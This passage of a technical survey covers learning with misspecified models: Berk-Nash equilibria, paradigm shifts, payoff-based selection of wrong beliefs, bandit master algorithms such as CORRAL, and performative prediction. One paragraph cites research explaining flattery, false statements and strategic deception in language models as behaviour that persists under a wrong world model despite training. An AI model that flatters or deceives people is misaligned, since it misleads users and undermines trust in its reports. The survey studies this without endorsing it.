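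If the rival's weight is w, the expected revenue from the low price is 12 + 56w. A seller who cares only about this period's revenue would therefore try the low price only if w were above one seventh. The rival is conditionally accurate, so it survives, but it never affects the price.

### The best fit among wrong beliefs

Often a wrong model does conflict with the data, and the decision maker keeps it because no other model is under consideration. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a definition that covers this case. They measure how badly a belief fits by

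misfit = sum over actions of (share of the time the agent takes the action × relative entropy of the belief's forecast for that action)

In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and those beliefs have the smallest misfit that its model allows, given those actions. If the misfit is zero, the equilibrium is self-confirming. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners with wrong models settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

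The example above uses their prices and sales, but their seller makes a smaller mistake. The seller knows that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and considers intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, are just outside both ranges. If the seller always charged 10, a price of 2 would appear to bring in more under the best-fitting values, and if the seller always charged 2, a price of 10 would. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that the intercept is 40 and the slope 3⅓, so both prices appear to bring in 66.7.

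This model's forecasts are 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, while the true averages are 34 and 2. Its misfit is about 0.52 nats per period. As long as the seller keeps to these proportions, a correct rival that starts at one in a million would reach even odds in about 27 periods. The first seller's model is much worse but far safer from being displaced, because that seller never takes the action that would reveal its error.

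### Switching to a rival that fits better

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026) studies an agent who considers a rival model. The agent acts on one model at a time and tracks how well both explain the data so far. The agent switches if the rival's likelihood divided by the current model's likelihood exceeds a fixed threshold above one, and can later switch back by the same rule. A model *persists* against a rival if an agent who starts with it has a positive probability of eventually using it forever.

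Ba shows that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the correct one, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model would have a positive probability of settling into. For the model to persist, the agent must start with beliefs concentrated near that equilibrium.

The first seller shows why the starting beliefs matter. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the rival is the correct model. At the high price, the correct model's forecasts are the same as those of the wrong model with a level of 7. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is therefore

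likelihood ratio = current probability of level 7 ÷ initial probability of level 7

With five equally likely levels, this ratio can never exceed 5, so the seller never switches. But if the seller had started with 50 equally likely levels, from 7 to 56, the ratio would climb towards 50 and pass the threshold, usually within a few periods. The seller would then try the low price, sell about 34 units and have no reason to return to the high price. Both versions of the wrong model eventually make the same forecasts at the high price, but the version with 50 levels makes less accurate forecasts at first, which raises the ratio.

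A correct model with many unknown values has the same kind of disadvantage. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the paper, Ba concludes that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

Having too many rival models can also make an agent abandon the correct one. If the agent starts with the correct model and has nothing left to estimate, Ville's bound gives any one rival at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 10. With four rivals, the chance that at least one reaches that ratio is at most 40%. With an unlimited number, some rival will happen to fit the noise. Ba finds that the conditions for persistence also apply with several rivals if the threshold is high enough for the number of rivals.

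In one of Ba's applications, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and hold safe assets, so they see nothing to contradict their beliefs. Extremely optimistic investors trade and gradually learn what the market is really like. Ba therefore expects extreme pessimism to last longer. In another application, people who misjudge their own ability attribute surprising results to something else, such as a teammate's ability. Overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence in this case, because the overconfident person's belief about the teammate reinforces itself.

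### When a better fit leads to a worse decision

Ba's agent chooses models by how well they fit. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* (2023), a model instead spreads through a population if the people who use it earn more. Each generation inherits its models, estimates their unknown values from the previous generation's actions and results, and chooses the actions that look best. A small group of mutants then adopts a broader model, which contains the old one as a special case. Fudenberg and Lanzani say that the old equilibrium *resists* the mutation if, for a vanishingly small group, behaviour can return to what it was.

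A mutation that doesn't improve the fit can always fail in this way, since the mutants have no reason to act differently. Every self-confirming equilibrium therefore resists every mutation of this kind. If the broader model contains the truth, the only other equilibria that resist the mutation are those where people already take the best action.

The more surprising cases involve models that fit better but are still wrong. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, people choose how hard to work and believe that they pay tax at a flat rate. The real rate is one sixth on income up to about 5.33 and eleven twelfths above that. Effort can be 3, 4 or 5, and income equals effort plus a random shock. The costs of effort here are 0, 0.70 and 1.38. (The published cost of effort 4 is 0.5, but nobody who believed in a flat rate would then choose 5, as the example requires. A cost of 0.70 reproduces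 the paper's results.)

| Effort | Actual average payoff | Forecast by the flat-rate model | Forecast by the mutants' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.498 | 2.37 | 2.711 |
| 4 | 2.602 | 2.46 | 2.704 |
| 5 | 2.596 | 2.57 | 2.603 |

People with the flat-rate model work at level 5, which is slightly too much. In the mutants' model, the tax rate rises smoothly with income. It fits the existing data better, but those data come from people who work at level 5, whose incomes are near the point where the rate jumps. The mutants assume that the rate rises as steeply at all incomes, so they work at level 3 and earn less than everybody else. Their share of the population shrinks, and the flat-rate model survives.

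Even a slight improvement to a model can reduce its users' revenue. Fudenberg and Lanzani modify Esponda and Pouzo's seller example so that it has many equilibria, which differ in the share of sellers charging the low price, 2. Mutants consider slightly wider ranges for the intercept and the slope. If more than about 97% of sellers charge 2, the old model's most obvious flaw is that it underestimates sales at that price. The mutants correct this mainly by raising the intercept, which makes the high price look better, and their revenue falls from about 67 to 20. If fewer sellers charge 2, the mutants mainly raise the slope, charge 2 and prosper.

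Mutants can also change how others act without prospering themselves. Fudenberg and Lanzani's example is thalidomide, which worked for insomnia. Doctors began to give it for morning sickness because they saw a similarity between the two conditions. This was disastrous for the babies, but it also showed that the drug stops blood vessels from growing. Doctors already believed that stopping this growth would slow myeloma, a cancer, and thalidomide became a successful treatment for it. The model that led to the disaster could disappear, but the evidence it produced would still have changed how users of the old model acted.

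### Profiting from a mistake about a rival

*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) finds that when one person's results don't depend on how others respond, people with a correct model do at least as well in the long run as people with a wrong one, unless the data fail to identify the truth. With that exception, selection by payoff doesn't favour wrong models in these problems. In games, a mistake can benefit the person who makes it by changing how the opponent behaves.

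Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Two firms with correct models produce 4 each and earn 16 each. Now one firm comes to believe that the price depends only on its own output:

price = level − 0.5 × own output

A correct firm facing an output of q does best to produce 6 − q/2, which makes the price also 6 − q/2. The mistaken firm therefore finds that a level of 6 fits perfectly. It produces 6, its opponent cuts back to 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18. He and Libgober use a mistake of this type, resembling an "illusion of control", to show how a wrong model can invade a population of correct ones.

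The advantage shrinks as the mistaken firms become common and start to meet each other. Suppose firms meet at random and correct firms recognise which kind they face. Each mistaken firm chooses the level that best fits its average price.

| Share of mistaken firms | Mistaken firms' average profit | Correct firms' average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| 30% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 60% | 12.8 | 13.6 |
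| Near 100% | 11.5 | 13.0 |

Each model spreads here when few firms use it, so neither can drive the other out. If a model's share grows when the firms using it earn more than average, the population settles with about 30% of firms using the wrong model.

A firm that committed to producing 6 would do just as well in this market. He and Libgober mainly argue that learning gives the mistaken firm an extra advantage when conditions vary. If the 12 in the price formula is sometimes 30, a mistaken firm that re-estimates the level in each case earns 65 on average against correct firms, which earn 58 against each other. A firm that commits to the best single output for both cases earns only 55. He and Libgober give general conditions under which the correct model is safe from any rival with fixed beliefs but not from one that draws wrong conclusions from data.

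In the main example, firms receive private signals about demand and also have to learn how strongly price responds to total supply. Some firms overestimate how closely their rivals' signals resemble their own. They therefore misjudge how much their rivals are producing, which leads them to misjudge how price responds to supply. If firms meet at random, this mistake earns them more than the correct model would. The same mistake costs them money if they already know how price responds or if they meet only each other.

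He and Libgober also describe *stability reversals*, where whichever of two models dominates earns its users more than the other does, much as each of the bank's flat models forecast well when the bank followed it. A newer version of the paper, *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025), adds that some wrong models do well against correct ones only once they have a large share of the population. What the users of such a model learn from meeting each other changes how they play against everybody else. The model couldn't spread from a small share, even if it would do well starting from a large enough one.

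### Selecting by accuracy or by reward

Selection by Bayes' rule and selection by payoff can have opposite effects on the same model. In the population of sellers who charge both prices, suppose a few are certain that sales are 33 − 3 × price. This model forecasts badly at the low price, predicting 27 sales instead of 34, a loss of 24.5 nats per period. Bayes' rule would almost eliminate it at once. But sellers who believe it charge the low price, which is the right choice, so they earn 68 while the others average less than 67. Fudenberg and Lanzani find that selection by payoff can't return such a population to its old behaviour. The other sellers either move to the low price too or disappear.

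A more accurate model doesn't necessarily earn more reward here, because a decision depends on only a few features of a model, such as which price looks better. Most forecasting errors don't change that comparison, and some improve it. Massari and Newton (2022), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, argue more broadly that when every available model is wrong, beliefs and actions that are consistent with each other generally maximise neither likelihood nor payoff.

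Selection by reward removes the guarantee that a conditionally accurate component had under Bayes' rule, as the duopoly shows. But it can also spread a correct model whose weight would stay low inside a single decision maker. If the first seller, who always charges 10, gave the correct model a weight of one in a million, that model would never affect the price. Suppose instead that in a population of such sellers, one in a million is certain of the correct model. That seller charges 2 and earns 68, while the others earn 20. If each model's share grows in proportion to its earnings, the correct model reaches half the population in about 11 generations.

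This depends on the rare sellers being certain. Fudenberg and Lanzani's mutants keep the old explanations alongside the new ones, and in a self-confirming equilibrium the old ones still fit the data perfectly, so the mutants may go on charging 10. Fudenberg and Lanzani think it less plausible that people would discard the best explanations they inherited. If so, a correct model will rarely be tested.

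### What experimentation changes

One period at the low price would be enough for the first seller to find out that its model is wrong. The model would predict 6 sales, the seller would make about 34, and the model would lose 392 nats. A rival with a probability of one in a million needs only 13.8 nats to reach even odds. But the seller would probably see the test as a bad investment, because it expects to lose 8 in revenue for about a five-in-a-million chance of discovering a price that earns 48 more per period. A patient seller would run the test only if the gains would last for more than about 33,000 periods.

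Experimenting doesn't help if the seller has no correct rival model to switch to. Suppose the seller charges 2 in one period out of ten and considers only the original five levels. The best-fitting level rises from 7 to 10 because the data now include some very high sales. The high price then looks even better than before, with a forecast revenue of 50, compared with 18 for the low price. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that more experimentation can correct false beliefs about untried actions when the agent's model is correct, but may never do so when the model is wrong.

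Differences between people can provide the same evidence as deliberate experiments. In another of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, sellers ask for what an object is worth to them, which is 1, 2 or 3, and each object is worth 3.1 more to the buyer. Buyers don't realise that a higher asking price means a better object. They bid 2 and gain 1.90 on average. They expect a bid of 3 to gain 1.85, but it would gain 2.27. Mutants who drop the assumption that price and quality are unrelated learn nothing useful, because nobody has ever bought an object from a seller who asks for 3. But if some buyers happen to like the objects more than others do, the keen ones bid 3. Their purchases reveal the quality of the objects priced at 3, and mutants whose model allows for the connection then bid 3 and do better. Fudenberg and Lanzani expect deliberate experiments to bring about this change more slowly, because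 they think mutations that force people to experiment are rare compared with those that respond to a model's poor fit.

People may also keep a wrong model when they have evidence against it. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel gave people repeated feedback on a problem where many neglect the base rate, which is how common something is before any test result comes in. The mistakes lasted despite ample opportunity to learn. Esponda and colleagues attribute this to confidence, because people whose mental model leaves out something important feel sure of their first answer and pay less attention to the feedback.

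A decision maker could instead allow for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) analyses an agent who hedges against this possibility, but hedges less when a model has explained past observations well. That seems sensible when a good record is evidence of a good model. But the first seller would probably stop hedging when hedging was needed, because the wrong model has a perfect record at the high price.

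*Epistemic Traps* (2026) adapts the Berk-Nash approach to explain why flattery, false statements and strategic deception persist in language models despite reinforcement learning. It treats them as rational behaviour under a wrong model of the world, not as passing faults in training. If that is right, more training data of the same kind may not change the behaviour, just as more sales at the high price do not change the seller's.

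Thompson sampling experiments routinely. It picks a model at random in proportion to its posterior weight and acts as though it were true, so even a model with a low weight is occasionally used. *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling with two actions and a wrong class of models. Depending on the case, the algorithm's beliefs settle on the correct model, settle on an incorrect one or keep moving between models forever. A correct model with a weight of one in a million would first be picked after about a million rounds, unless evidence from actions taken under other models raised its weight sooner.

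## Bandit algorithms that learn only when they are chosen

The seller's correct model was accurate from the start and only had to be tested. Other components perform poorly at first and become good with practice, which they may never get under selective feedback.

In the *bandit problem*, the standard model of selective feedback, a system chooses one of several actions on each round and sees only that action's reward. Its regret here is the reward the best fixed action would have earned minus the reward the system earned.

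Now suppose the options are learning algorithms. On each round, a *master algorithm* picks one learner, follows its advice and gives it the result as feedback. The other learners get no feedback, so they don't change. A learner's weight is the probability that the master picks it.

For example, a website recommends one article to each visitor and records only whether the visitor reads it. One program makes fixed recommendations, which 70% of visitors read. A second program learns by experimenting on the first 5,000 visitors it serves. Only 20% of them read the recommended article, but 90% of the visitors it serves after that do. Over a million visitors, the learning program on its own would have 896,500 readers, compared with 700,000 for the fixed program.

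### A learner followed on 1% of rounds

If the master gives the learner 1% of visitors, the learner needs 500,000 rounds to finish experimenting instead of 5,000. By the end of the million rounds it has served 10,000 visitors, half of them badly because it was still experimenting. Its average success rate is 55%, although it now succeeds with 90% of visitors. A master that compares averages would still choose the fixed program, and would keep choosing it until about round 1,750,000 if the run continued. The site ends the million rounds with 698,500 readers, 198,000 fewer than the learner would have won alone.

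Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, give a general formula. Suppose a learner running alone has regret U(n) after n rounds. If the master follows it with probability p, then the regret of its advice, counted over all T rounds whether or not the master takes it, is about

U(pT) ÷ p

The website's learner loses 3,500 readers when it experiments alone. If the master follows it on 1% of rounds, the loss by this measure is 100 times as large. For the many bandit algorithms whose regret grows like √n, the factor is only 10.

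### How exponential weighting starves a slow learner

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) explains why a master can fail if it treats the learners as ordinary actions and runs a standard bandit algorithm on them. The algorithm's guarantee compares the master with how the learners performed during the run, and a learner that the master rarely picks performs much worse than it would have alone.

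Their main example is EXP3, which chooses each learner with probability proportional to e^(−η × estimated total loss). The *learning rate* η sets how strongly the master reacts to new results. Since the master observes only the chosen learner's loss in each round, it estimates the totals by *importance weighting*, dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that learner. A failure by a learner with a 1% chance of selection therefore counts as 100 failures. The estimate is right on average because the master observes, on average, only one in 100 of the rounds in which that learner would have failed.

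Suppose the website's master starts with even odds and a learning rate of 0.001, which is about the usual size for a million rounds. While the learner experiments, it fails with 80% of visitors and the fixed program with 30%, so the learner's estimated total gets worse by 0.5 per round on average. If the estimates follow their averages exactly, then

chance of picking the learner after t rounds = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(t/2000))

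Over all future rounds, these chances add up to only 2,000 × ln 2, or about 1,386 visitors. The learner needs 5,000, so it never finishes experimenting. In a real run, noise in the estimates would give it some extra visitors, but far fewer than the 3,600 it still lacks. Experts inside a neural network can similarly get too little data to learn.

One remedy is to guarantee each learner a minimum probability of being chosen. With a floor of 1%, the website's learner would finish experimenting after roughly 365,000 rounds. But by then its estimated total would be about 180,000 failures worse than the fixed program's, because importance weighting estimates its failures over all rounds, not only those on which the master followed it. At 0.2 fewer failures per round, it would need another 900,000 rounds to catch up. Agarwal and colleagues note that adding enough exploration to EXP3 raises the master's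 regret from order √T to order T^(2/3) when every learner's own regret is of order √T. Over a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants.

With some learners, no master can guarantee low regret. Agarwal and colleagues describe two learners, each with its own pair of actions. Each learner tries one of its actions on the first round, works out from the loss which of the two is better, and plays that action from then on. If the master follows the wrong learner on the first round, the other never gets the feedback it needs and may play its worse action forever. Any master therefore has a fixed amount of regret per round on average in at least one of two possible environments, even though one of the learners would have had constant regret if run alone.

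### The corralling algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring learners to be *stable*. Importance weighting gives a learner rare, large losses instead of frequent, small ones. Let ρ be the largest factor by which the weighting multiplies a loss. A learner is stable if its regret grows by a factor of at most ρ^α, for some α between zero and one. They show that many standard algorithms are stable, sometimes after simple changes, typically with α between ¼ and ½.

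Their master, CORRAL, then works as follows. It picks a learner at random according to the current probabilities, follows its advice and divides the observed loss by the probability of that choice. The chosen learner receives this enlarged loss, and the others receive zero. The master uses the same estimates to update its probabilities, but with a different formula from EXP3:

1 ÷ new probability = 1 ÷ old probability + η × (estimated loss − λ)

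The number λ is the same for all learners and makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula comes from a *log-barrier regulariser*, a penalty of −ln p for each learner, which goes to infinity as the learner's probability p approaches zero. Under EXP3, 1/p can grow exponentially with a learner's estimated losses, but with this formula it grows only in proportion to them. Even at the same learning rate, the two formulas give the website's learner very different probabilities.

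| Rounds | Chance of picking the learner, EXP3 | Visitors served, EXP3 | Chance of picking the learner, log barrier | Visitors served, log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 27% | 760 | 38% | 880 |
| 5,000 | 7.6% | 1,230 | 26% | 1,820 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1,370 | 16% | 2,840 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 1,390 | 9% | 4,030 |

With the log barrier, the learner's chance of being chosen in round t eventually falls like 2,000 ÷ t. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the learner eventually completes any finite amount of experimenting. Here it finishes after about 34,000 rounds, when its chance is still 5.6%. Its chance reaches 50% at about round 118,000, and the site ends up with about 872,000 readers, compared with 699,000 under EXP3.

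CORRAL also sets a minimum probability of choosing each learner, mainly to keep the importance weights finite. It mixes its probabilities with an even choice among the learners, which has a weight of 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. With two learners and a million rounds, the minimum is one in two million, which is too small for a learner to learn anything.

Finally, the master keeps a separate learning rate for each learner and raises it when that learner's probability falls. With two learners, the first increase comes when a learner's probability drops below a quarter, and another follows each time it drops below half its value at the last increase. In a run of a million rounds, each increase is about 7.5%, and together they multiply the rate by less than five. The master therefore responds faster if a rarely chosen learner starts to do well. Most bandit algorithms of this family lower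 their learning rates over time. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) still uses CORRAL's rising rate to control the regret that comes from consulting a learner rarely.

### What each term of the guarantee costs

Let M be the number of learners and R the regret that one of them would have alone. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Agarwal and colleagues prove that CORRAL's regret, measured against the best decision available to that learner, is at most

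M ÷ η + T × η − ρ ÷ η + ρ^α × R

The first term is the loss from finding out which learner to follow, which is larger if the master reacts slowly. The second is the loss from reacting to noise, which is larger if the master reacts quickly. The fourth is the loss from starvation, which is larger if the learner's probability ever became small, because ρ is then large. The third term reduces the total and comes from the rising learning rate. The master lowers a learner's probability only if other learners have been doing better than that learner's advice, so it has already gained something relative to that learner.

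If α is 1 and η is small enough, the credit cancels the extra regret from starvation. With the best such η, the bound becomes √(MT) + M × R, so the master's regret is within a factor of about M of the learner's own, plus the usual regret of a bandit problem. But setting η this way requires knowing R in advance and gives very small learning rates. For the website, the theorem's formula makes the first term alone nearly four million, so the theorem guarantees nothing over a million visitors, even though the log barrier works well in the example.

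### When the master sees every outcome

With *full information*, the system receives the reward that every action would have earned, so every learner can update on every round. The website's learner would then finish experimenting after 5,000 visitors, whatever its weight. Under the EXP3 formula, its weight would fall to 7.6% and recover to even odds after another 12,500 visitors. The components in a Bayesian mixture are in the same situation, because they all receive a score on every outcome.

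The number of learners, M, also matters much less with full information, where regret grows only as √(ln M). CORRAL's bound grows at least as fast as √M, and Agarwal and colleagues left open whether a master algorithm could make this dependence logarithmic without losing its other advantages.

The log barrier is also slow to promote a component that starts with a low probability. Suppose a program that already succeeds with 90% of visitors starts with a probability of one in a million. At the same learning rate as before, EXP3 would take about 69,000 rounds on average to bring it to even odds with the fixed program. The log barrier would take about five billion rounds, because 1/p must fall from a million in small, equal steps. CORRAL avoids this by starting all learners with equal probabilities, but with a million learners, each would still start at one in a million.

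### The losses that no master can avoid

Until the website's learner has served 5,000 visitors, nothing distinguishes it from a program that will never get past 20%. A master that lets it finish experimenting loses 2,500 readers if the learner never improves, while a master that drops it early loses up to 196,500 if the learner would have improved. If the learner never improved, the log barrier would lose the site about 5,800 readers over the million rounds, compared with about 700 for EXP3.

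Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Their master algorithm chooses between a small set of decision rules and a larger set that contains it. For a broad class of such algorithms, if regret against the small set is at most C√T, then on some problem regret against the large set is at least about (L ÷ C) × √T, where L is the logarithm of the number of rules in the large set.

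Suppose L is 100 and there are a million rounds. Ignoring constants, a master that keeps its regret against the small set to 1,000 may have regret of 100,000 against the large one. It can reduce its regret against the large set to 10,000 only by letting its regret against the small set rise to 10,000. An algorithm that knew which set to use would have regret of 1,000 on the small set and 10,000 on the large one, and with full information a master can come close to both.

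In their proof, one action is safe but reveals nothing, while the others reveal how every rule would have done but usually earn less. Learning whether *any* rule beats the safe action takes about as many rounds of the revealing actions as learning which one does. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for linear bandits, where rewards are a linear function of each action's features.

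Choosing between learners can add regret even when one of them has none. Pacchiano, Rao and their co-authors construct a case in which one learner has zero regret and the other improves so quickly that the master can never determine with certainty which is better. The master's regret is then at least of order √T ÷ ln T. They also show that if the master is given neither the growth rate of the best learner's regret nor the reward of the best action, its own regret can grow strictly faster than the best learner's.

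The number of good options matters too. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed actions, several of which are tied for best. If 25 out of 100 are best, an algorithm can save effort by trying a small random sample and ignoring the rest. But if only one is best, the sample will probably miss it. The paper proves that any algorithm close to optimal when 25 are best must have about √25, or five, times the best achievable regret when only one is, ignoring logarithms.

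### Giving neglected learners more chances

Other masters work differently from CORRAL. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) runs about 2 ln T copies of each learner and judges the learner by its median copy, which adds a logarithmic factor to the regret. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) uses one of a family of methods that test statistically whether a learner is doing worse than its guarantee allows.

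*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) describes a master algorithm that doesn't need to know the learners' regret guarantees in advance. The master estimates how much regret each learner has caused so far and picks the one with the smallest total. A learner that has rarely been picked has caused little regret, so it eventually gets picked again. In a test with several copies of the same unreliable algorithm, this method's average regret was 431, compared with 5,498 for CORRAL and 5,892 for EXP3, because it could exploit whichever copy happened to do well.

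If the best learner's regret is d√T, the method's regret is of order d²√T for a fixed number of learners, and Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile note that no master can generally do better without further knowledge. Squaring d makes the bound large for slow starters. The website's learner has a d of about 50 at its worst, so the bound is 2.5 million readers, which guarantees nothing with only a million visitors. By a rough calculation, the method's default setting would give this learner only one or two thousand of those visitors, so it would be starved of data here too.

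Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, apply the same method to reinforcement learners and show that each learner's share of the rounds is proportional to 1/d². A learner whose d is ten times that of the best learner therefore gets about 1% as many rounds. One experiment compared algorithms for choosing among five step sizes for agents controlling simulated bodies. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, did best at first but then stopped improving because it kept choosing an agent that had led early on. The regret-balancing master kept trying the others and finished ahead. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of learners, which Afshar and Pacchiano describe as a barrier to using it on a large scale.

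*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) reduces the d² in the bound to d, on average over problems drawn from a prior that the master knows. In the paper's experiments, letting learners train on one another's data consistently improved the master's results. It also helped a master with a wrong prior to recover, provided that at least one learner had a correct one. But shared data only covers actions that some learner took, so a learner whose advantage lies in an action that no other learner tries still has to wait until the master chooses it.

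## Deployed predictors retrained on data they have changed

A bandit algorithm can switch between learners from one round to the next. Many organisations instead deploy one model, collect data while it is in use, train a new model on those data and deploy it. Other models have no influence until someone decides to replace the deployed one.

Perdomo and colleagues, who described the lending bank, built a theory of this cycle. It mainly uses a *distribution map*, which gives the data distribution that deploying each possible model would produce. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces itself.

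### When retraining settles down

Suppose a video site predicts whether visitors will finish each video. If the predictions had no effect, visitors would finish 70% of short videos and 30% of long ones. But the site gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Each percentage point above 50% in a prediction adds a quarter of a point to the real rate, and each point below 50% subtracts a quarter. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts 0.5 + θ for short videos and 0.5 − θ for long ones. Retraining to minimise squared error gives

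new θ = 0.2 + 0.25 × old θ

θ starts at zero, moves to 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, and approaches 0.2667. At that value, the site predicts that visitors will finish 76.7% of short videos, and they do. This model is stable but not optimal. At the optimum, θ = 0.4, the site would predict 90% and visitors would finish 80%. The squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because the exaggerated prediction makes behaviour easier to predict.

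Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity < 1

*Sensitivity* is how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. *Smoothness* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. *Strong convexity* is the least curvature the loss has as the parameters change. In the video example, the three values are 0.25, 2 and 2, so the ratio is 0.25, and each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to a quarter of what it was.

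If the ratio is one or more, retraining may never settle. A navigation app that sends everyone down the fastest road can make that road the slowest, and after retraining it may send everyone back. If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can cause such cycles. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies how hard it is to find stable models when the ratio is one or more. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) looks for stable mixtures of models because, under strong feedback, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. In such a mixture, several models can keep some weight although none would be stable if deployed alone.

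### A weak signal under strong feedback

Suppose clicks on a platform depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and only 10% on the item's quality. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that repeated retraining can still recover the quality ranking. In the simplest version, each retraining gives

new prediction = s × quality + b × old prediction

With s = 0.1 and b = 0.9, each retraining shrinks the first model's influence by 10% and adds a new contribution from quality, so the predictions converge to quality.

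If b is above one, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt considers two remedies. The first penalizes large predictions, which divides the right-hand side by 1 + δ, where δ is the strength of the penalty. Retraining then converges if b is between zero and 1 + δ. The second rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining, which works for any positive b. Both give predictions proportional to quality, so the ranking is right even if their values are wrong. With the 90:10 split and rescaling, a platform whose first predictions were uncorrelated with quality would reach a correlation above 0.98 within 24 retrainings, if quality and predictions both average zero.

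The ranking may still be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose quality contributes 1 to video A's score and 0.8 to video B's, but b is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. Without a penalty, their scores settle at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the lower-quality video ranks higher. In this case, a penalty with δ above 1 puts A back above B.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If developers train each model on a new mixture of 10% real text and 90% text from its predecessor, the error falls tenfold in about 22 generations. If they instead keep all the old text and add a new batch of the same mixture each generation, the error after t generations is roughly proportional to t^−0.1, so a tenfold reduction takes about ten billion generations. The Bayesian mixture in the linear forecasting model also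 never discards old data, which is why it was slow. These calculations assume unlimited data and models that fit their training text perfectly.

### Why a better challenger can look worse

Strong feedback can also produce two stable models, like the bank's flat forecasts of 30% and 10%. Suppose the bank now uses a single model that predicts the same risk for everybody, and retrains it on the latest loans. If the first model predicts 21%, just above the 20% threshold for charging the high rate, every later model predicts 30%, but if it predicts 19%, every later model predicts 10%.

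*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce don't contradict them. This gives the deployed model an advantage whenever a bank tests a rival on past loans.

| Model | On loans made under the 30% model | On loans made under the 10% model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 30% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predicts 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

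If the 30% model is in use, the 10% model looks worse, with an error of 0.25 against 0.21. But if the bank deployed it, its error would be only 0.09. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a challenger's loss into two parts:

loss in use = loss on the incumbent's data + change in loss when its own data replace them

For the 10% model, this is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and a test on old records measures only the 0.25. They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. Steering helps borrowers in this example, but a platform could also reduce its loss by pushing people towards behaviour that is easy to predict but bad for them.

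Testing a challenger on the incumbent's data is most misleading when feedback is strong and the two models make very different predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyse outcomes that equal a base value plus α times the prediction, plus noise. Suppose the incumbent is stable and the challenger's prediction differs from the incumbent's by d. On the incumbent's data, the challenger is wrong by d on average. If the challenger were deployed, the outcome would move by αd towards its prediction, leaving an average error of (1 − α) × d. At α = 0.8, the test therefore overstates the squared error due to this difference 25-fold. If α is negative, outcomes move away from predictions and the test understates this error. At α = −0.5, it would be 2.25 times as large in use as in the test.

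A conditionally accurate challenger doesn't have this problem, because it accounts for the incumbent's output. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest training such a model by recording each deployed prediction and using it as an input, alongside the person's other features. The model can then estimate what would happen under a different prediction.

Recording predictions isn't always enough. If the deployed model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, the data can't in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which they can:

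- The deployed predictions include some randomness.
- The deployed model is more complex than the real relationship between features and outcomes.
- Predictions come in discrete steps while outcomes otherwise vary smoothly with features, so that very similar people receive different predictions.

A trial deployment provides the randomness directly. If the bank gave the low rate to 100 randomly chosen applicants, about 10 would default instead of 30, and the bank would have good reason to switch. But a small trial works only if each person responds to their own prediction. If a navigation app sends 1% of drivers down a side road, the road stays clear, and the trial doesn't show what would happen if everyone took it.

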